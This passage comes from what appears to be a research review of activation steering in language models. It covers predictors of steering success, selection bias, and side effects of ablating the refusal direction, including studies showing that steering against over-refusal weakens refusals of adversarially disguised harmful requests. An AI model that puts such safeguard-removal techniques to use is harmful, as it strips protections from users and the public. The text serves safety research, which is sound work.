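In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looked at the model's output instead of the spread of the examples. Billa used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores by applying the model's final step. A_lin is the share of prompts on which the correct next token then ranks first, and A_mlp is the same share after a small trained network has adjusted the activation. These two measures and a measure of how unstable each layer is form the Linear Accessibility Profile.

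The profile distinguishes three cases. If A_lin is high, a difference-in-means vector should work. If A_lin is low but A_mlp is high, the layer contains the answer in a form the output step can't read, so steering should need a nonlinear method. If both are low, the layer doesn't yet contain the answer, and no method should work there.

Billa tested the first prediction on 24 concept families, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". In five models, the highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of +0.86 to +0.91 with the largest increase in the target word's probability. Many families scored near zero on both measures, which raises the correlation. Among families with an A_lin above 0.1 (at most 14 per model), the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three. One exception was the family for even and odd numbers,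 which had an A_lin of 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B, although steering raised the target word's probability by less than one percentage point.

The other two cases have less support. Billa didn't test whether nonlinear methods work where the profile recommends them, and a low A_mlp shows only that one small network failed to recover the answer. "Nonlinear" may also be the wrong description of the middle case. In a related experiment, ordinary linear probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. The information in those early layers was linearly readable, but not along directions the output step uses.

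The predictors' correlations are hard to compare because each study measured a different kind of success:

| Predictor | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| separation (Bas and Novak) | judge's scores for 50 behaviors | −0.05 |
| directional agreement (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | shift in multiple-choice answers, 38 datasets | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| signal-to-noise ratio (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | shift in multiple-choice answers, 38 datasets | 0.69 to 0.82 |
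| highest A_lin (Billa) | change in one word's probability, 24 families | 0.86 to 0.91 |

For behaviors such as sycophancy, the two predictors in the middle are probably the most useful. A_lin requires a single correct next word, which a sycophantic or malicious answer doesn't have. It also predicted poorly when Billa compared concepts with less uniform prompts and answers, with a correlation of 0.18 that was not statistically significant.

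Another option is to start steering and predict from the model's early response whether it will work. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on how the vector changed the activations over the first six tokens of an answer. The classifier predicted whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong, and scored about 0.72 out of 1 on new concepts.

### What poor steering may mean

A single vector may fail because the model uses different signals for the same behavior in different situations. Each signal may need its own direction, and averaging those directions into one vector will partly cancel them. Refusal on instruction, which even five directions failed to control, could be an example.

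But a behavior can also be compact and still have no useful difference in means. Suppose it occurs when the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and not when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the steering vector is zero. Yet two neurons are enough to detect the behavior, one that responds when the sum of the coordinates is positive and one that responds when it is negative.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for structure that steering with a single vector misses. Their method maps activations into a space where a curved arrangement becomes straighter, adds a vector there and maps the result back, so the change depends on the original activation. In two small models, this usually steered behaviors such as power-seeking better than adding a single vector directly to the activations. On artificial data, its advantage was greatest when the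 data were strongly curved.

They also report that real activations lie on a curved surface, because paths along a learned surface were longer than straight lines. This is weaker evidence because they measured the paths on the scale of the activations and the straight lines in an autoencoder's compressed coordinates. A uniform difference in scale between the two would change the ratio of the lengths even if the surface were flat.

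A vector may also steer poorly because the researcher chose the wrong layer. Billa tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Paris" to questions about London. The vector had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the model and a common default, but at layer 22 the model said Big Ben was in the heart of Paris. Braun used only layer 13. Bas and Novak tested only layer 15 and acknowledge that other layers might work for some of the behaviors they failed to steer.

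Poorly chosen prompts are another possibility, though rewording them often doesn't seem to help. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote the training prompts in seven ways. The resulting vectors were quite different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but mostly the same datasets remained hard to steer. All seven versions used the same underlying questions, however, so a flaw in the questions would affect every version. Braun and colleagues accept that low agreement could mean either that the model has no consistent direction for the behavior or that the training data fails to bring it out.

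### What good steering may mean

Good steering can also mislead, because some outputs are easy to push. Near the end of the model, adding a vector d changes the token scores by approximately

change in scores ≈ W_U d

where W_U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into scores. If d points toward the word "Paris", the model will write "Paris" more often. A steered OLMo model even placed the British government there. A researcher could get a similar effect by copying the row for "Paris" from W_U, without examining any activations, so success at a late layer doesn't show that the vector represents what the model knows about cities.

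A vector could pass the tests of truth cones just by favoring "Yes", and multiple-choice tests can have the same weakness. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that spurious biases can contribute substantially to how well steering works on a given input.

Refusals often open with stock phrases, but the refusal direction seems to do more than favor words such as "sorry". If that were all it did, ablating it in only the late layers of Qwen 1.8B should have had a larger effect than it did.

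### Selecting the successes

Suppose 40 out of 100 behaviors can each be steered with a single vector. If researchers publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, readers will see 36 successes and 18 failures. Steering will appear to work for two thirds of behaviors, when it actually works for two fifths. If compact behaviors are also easier to steer, the published cases will make behaviors in general look more compact than they are. Refusal became a standard example partly because it is easy to steer, so even a perfect account of how it works wouldn't correct this bias.

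Testing only a few models can also make steering look more reliable than it is. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three other steering methods that earlier studies had tried on only a handful of models. It covered up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement while some got worse. Researchers also report only the best layer, strength or candidate vector from an experiment. That is a reasonable way to show that control is possible, but it doesn't show how often a typical vector would work.

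Surveys also have selection effects. Braun chose the 36 datasets because earlier research had found mixed results on them, and Fan and colleagues would have reported a higher success rate if they had tested fewer formatting concepts. Nobody has a complete list of behaviors to sample from at random, so none of these studies can establish what share of behaviors a single vector controls.

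## Side effects on other behaviors and abilities

To check whether a behavior such as refusal can be changed without affecting anything else, researchers test a steered or ablated model on tasks that have little to do with that behavior. A changed score may indicate entanglement, which means that representations overlap, so changing one behavior also changes another behavior or an ability. But it can also come from an inaccurate steering vector, a general disturbance of the model or the choice of test.

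### Standard tests after refusal ablation

Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 of their models before and after ablating the refusal direction. In the largest model of each family, scores changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (science) | GSM8K (math problems) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
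| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, the scores barely changed. Among the smaller models, the main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, both statistically significant drops. The other three Qwen models had no comparable losses, so the cause is probably specific to Qwen 7B or to the vector chosen for it.

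Ablation lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models, by as much as 5.9 points in Yi 6B. The benchmark includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. Llama 3 8B normally rejects the premise, but after ablation it suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as national security and fear of panic. If rejecting a false premise is partly a form of refusal, ablation could lower the score without affecting what the model knows.

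Arditi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model to undo its safety training lowers its TruthfulQA score. Fine-tuning doesn't use the refusal vector, so errors in that vector are unlikely to be the only cause of lower scores.

### Crude vectors and shared representations

Some of the loss in TruthfulQA scores comes from the choice of vector. Wollschläger and colleagues compared their optimized refusal directions with difference-in-means directions. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 without an intervention, 47.8 after they ablated the difference-in-means direction, and 51.4 after they ablated the optimized one. Optimization therefore reduced the loss from 8.0 to 4.4 points, or by 45%. The average reduction over seven models was 40%, ranging from 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B to 61% in Qwen 2.5 14B. Ablating either direction ended refusals about equally often, so the model could stop refusing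 without the part of the loss that optimization avoided.

A crude vector can cause such a loss even when the model represents refusal and arithmetic separately. Suppose a model uses the first coordinate of its activations to decide whether to refuse and the second to do arithmetic, and a math problem produces (0, 1). Ablating the exact refusal direction, (1, 0), leaves this activation unchanged. But ablating a less accurate estimate, (0.8, 0.6), changes it to (−0.48, 0.64), which weakens the arithmetic signal by 36%. If arithmetic also depended on the first coordinate, ablating the exact refusal direction would damage it too.

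A vector that removes one behavior and spares another is therefore good evidence that the two can be separated, at least on the prompts tested. A failed search is weaker evidence that they share a representation, because a better search might succeed. The remaining 4.4-point loss on TruthfulQA in Gemma 2 2B could be partly due to the vector, because the search limited changes on harmless instructions but not on TruthfulQA. It could also come from a shared representation or from questions that touch on refusal. Comparing the loss on conspiracy questions with the loss on neutral ones would help distinguish these explanations.

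### Multiple-choice questions

Another experiment seems to show that refusal ablation can be very specific. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two formats, multiple-choice with four options and open-ended. When they ablated the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, the model became less likely to begin a refusal in the open-ended format, while the probability of the correct letter in the multiple-choice format stayed about the same.

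This is evidence that the direction doesn't carry the answers, but the ablation removed little in the multiple-choice format. At the layer where the refusal direction was strongest, its cosine similarity with the activations was about 0.035 for multiple-choice questions the model usually refused in the open format. It was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open versions of the same questions and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Ablation moves an activation by its length times this similarity, so it moved the multiple-choice activations by only about 3.5% of their length.

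The instruction to answer with a single letter seems to keep the refusal signal low. Adding it reduced the probability of starting a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. This leaves little refusal for ablation to remove, so the test can't show whether knowledge and refusal remain separate when both are active. A harder test would check whether open-ended answers are correct after ablation.

MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice tests with mostly harmless questions. Stable scores on them show that ablation doesn't cause general damage, but they provide little evidence about abilities the model uses when the refusal direction is active.

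### Robustness to adversarial prompts

An intervention can also preserve refusal on ordinary harmful requests and still weaken it on others. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steered four models to reduce over-refusal and looked for three kinds of specificity:

- general specificity, where fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same
- control specificity, where the model still refuses plainly harmful requests
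- robust specificity, where it still refuses them when they come with an adversarial prompt, meaning text written to get past refusals

They tried five steering methods. The results for the difference-in-means vector were typical (in each pair, the first figure is before steering and the second is after):

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses with adversarial prompts |
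|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84%, 92% | 97%, 93% | 55%, 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84%, 94% | 88%, 86% | 60%, 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68%, 100% | 95%, 87% | 92%, 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63%, 81% | 92%, 96% | 60%, 44% |

Steering mostly preserved general abilities. The clearest exception was one trained vector, which cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 29 points. Steering also mostly preserved ordinary refusals, although three methods reduced safe responses in Llama 3.2 3B by 7 or 8 points. Every method reduced robustness to adversarial prompts in all four models.

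This happened even though Goyal and Daumé had included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behavior, to keep the vector from pushing the model toward answering such requests. Before ablating the over-refusal direction, one method also made it orthogonal to the direction for correct refusals. Robustness still fell by 9 to 25 points with that method, which is another case in which orthogonal directions were not independent.

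Standard checks missed the problem because they use plainly worded requests, which may be far from the model's threshold for refusing. Suppose a model refuses when a signal reaches 1. A plainly harmful request produces a signal of 3, a disguised harmful request 1.3, and a harmless request that sounds dangerous 1.2. If steering lowers every signal by 0.5, the model still refuses the plainly harmful request (2.5), but it now answers both the harmless one (0.7) and the disguised one (0.8). A researcher who didn't test the disguised request would conclude that steering removed only over-refusal.

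Activations in Qwen are consistent with this. Along the two directions of greatest variation, harmful requests with adversarial prompts were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests were. But these two directions are only a small part of the activation, and earlier work found that models often still represent the harm in a disguised request. A steering vector that uses this representation might be more selective.

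The choice of steering strength may also have hidden the problem. Goyal and Daumé picked the strength that best combined answering harmless requests with refusing plain harmful ones. This favors strengths that do well on the ordinary refusal test, even if they weaken refusals of disguised requests.

Vectors for other behaviors can have a similar effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited vectors made from contrasting pairs of answers and found that they consistently changed how often adversarial prompts succeeded.

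### Choosing a vector by its side effects

Researchers can also set a limit on side effects before choosing a vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, Raj selected the steering strength that had the largest effect without lowering scores on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) by more than a fixed amount, then tested that setting on new questions without adjusting it.

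The steering effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the first and second measurements, but the limits on side effects held less reliably. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings both steered the behavior and stayed within the limit on the new questions. That share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

Not all of these failures reflect real damage. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit on all three benchmarks, each with at most 1,500 new questions. If steering changes 10% of the answers but corrects as many as it spoils, the interval still extends about 1.6 points below zero. So a harmless setting could fail the strictest test, and a setting that first passed by luck could fail the second time.

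Raj also tested the chosen settings on GSM8K and on predicting ordinary text, neither of which had influenced the selection. Some settings that preserved performance on the three protected benchmarks still reduced it on these tests. A few unchanged scores are therefore weak evidence that a behavior is separate from a model's other abilities, since a researcher can test only a small fraction of them.

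### Measuring many behaviors at once

Broader benchmarks reduce this problem. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, steered three models against refusal, hallucination and bias. They used five methods and measured the effects on 18 datasets in nine areas. They define entanglement as the size of the measured change in the areas they didn't target:

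entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

If the score on one dataset changes by 20 points and the scores on three others don't change, the measure is √(400/4) = 10. If all four scores change by 5 points, it is 5. The measure therefore gives large changes extra weight. It counts improvements as well as losses, and it doesn't test whether the underlying representations overlap.

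Reasoning was the most stable area, with an average entanglement below 2% whichever behavior the researchers targeted. Social behaviors, such as sycophancy and claiming human traits, changed the most, along with moral and political judgments. Entanglement in both areas exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the worst individual results, social behaviors deteriorated by 76%, and judgments of everyday morality deteriorated by 26% after refusal ablation. These are the extremes of many comparisons, so they don't represent the typical effect.

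The side effects also varied between models. Refusal ablation greatly worsened moral judgment in Llama but barely affected it in Qwen. If moral judgment depended on refusal in every model, these effects should have been more consistent. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another.

Different methods for the same target can also have different side effects. In Llama, two ways of reducing unsupported claims had opposite effects on a second kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts the text in its prompt. Because the target was the same, at least some of the difference must come from the choice of vector or where the researchers applied it. Siu and colleagues suggest that models may pack many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, but they offer this as a hypothesis and don't test it.

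Applying a vector only to prompts that resemble the target often reduced its side effects, because it left most unrelated prompts unsteered. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't separate the representations.

### Why a side effect doesn't prove overlap

In the largest survey so far, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviors affected 67 behaviors in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tried each steering vector at five strengths, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 4 on every behavior. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviors had a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

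About 64% of this variation lay along one axis, from long, detailed answers to short ones. This may be partly because the behaviors themselves are related. A shorter answer usually contains less explanation, so a vector for brevity will reduce explanation even if the model represents the two separately. But answer length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects, and about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the main axis.

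Many side effects also depended on which behavior in a pair the researchers steered. Among pairs where steering each behavior significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a longer answer has more room for caveats, while a model that starts by admitting uncertainty may have less to add.

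Overlap between two vectors can't explain this pattern by itself, because it is the same in both directions. Cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe to use.

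Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a vector would change activations in later layers and applying a probe for each behavior. Among the largest predicted effects, they got the direction of the effect right in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. Some side effects evidently arise as later layers process the vector, even if it overlaps little with the other behavior at the layer where the researchers added it.

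A side effect therefore shows that this particular intervention isn't selective. To show that two behaviors share a mechanism, researchers would also need to find components that respond to both, or show that vectors made in different ways produce the same side effect.

Average scores can also hide what an intervention does. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering away from social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the average scores did not show this.

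### Random vectors and other controls

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that even random steering vectors can weaken refusal. So if a vector for formal writing makes a model refuse less often, this doesn't prove that formality and refusal share a representation. Adding any vector of the same size might have disturbed the process that leads to refusal.

Researchers therefore need to compare a steering vector with several random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer, because the effects of random vectors vary. Suppose the formality vector reduces refusals by 5 percentage points, while random vectors reduce them by 4 on average, with results ranging from 1 to 8. Only 1 point of the reduction could then be attributed to formality, and even that difference could be chance.

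The side effects in Ong and colleagues' study pass this kind of test, because random directions changed the judge's scores by about 0.007 points, far less than the median significant effect. The study used steering strengths that did not make the text break down, which probably helped keep the random effects small.

A random vector can still be too weak a control, because it may disturb the output less than a real steering vector of the same length. Raj added two more controls. One was computed from the same examples with their labels shuffled, so the prompts were the same but the behavior no longer explained the difference between the two groups. The other changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by as much as the steering vector did. The real vectors steered the behaviors substantially better than all three controls. This is evidence that the intended effects are specific to the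 real vectors, but the side effects need the same comparison.

### Damage from addition and ablation

Ablation usually disrupts a model less than addition does on inputs that don't involve the target behavior. Arditi and colleagues compared ablating the refusal direction with subtracting the refusal vector, and the two methods ended refusals about equally well. On text that each model had written in response to ordinary instructions, ablation raised the average prediction loss by 0.003 to 0.068, while subtraction raised it by 0.102 to 0.599. In Llama 3 8B, the typical probability of the next token was 82% without an intervention, 81% with ablation and 64% with subtraction.

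The difference comes from how far each intervention moves a harmless activation. Suppose the average component along the refusal direction is 4.8 for harmful requests and −0.2 for harmless ones. Subtracting the gap of 5 moves a typical harmful request to −0.2, the harmless average, but it also moves a typical harmless request to −5.2, far outside the usual range. Ablation sets both components to zero, so the harmless request moves by only 0.2.

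The comparison was less clear on responses written by another model. In three Llama models, subtraction slightly lowered the prediction loss on these responses. Prediction loss also depends on style, so an intervention can lower it by bringing the model's style closer to that of the text, even if it doesn't preserve the model's abilities any better.

Ablation sets a component of the model's activations to zero, so it changes the activations on harmless requests more when that component is normally far from zero. One method in *SteeringSafety* avoids this by moving the component to its average on examples without the behavior. When used against refusal, this method had a higher ratio of intended effect to side effects than ordinary ablation (7.9 versus 6.7 in Llama, and 9.7 versus 4.6 in Qwen). But *SteeringSafety* applied it at one layer and ordinary ablation at all layers, which may explain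 some of the difference.
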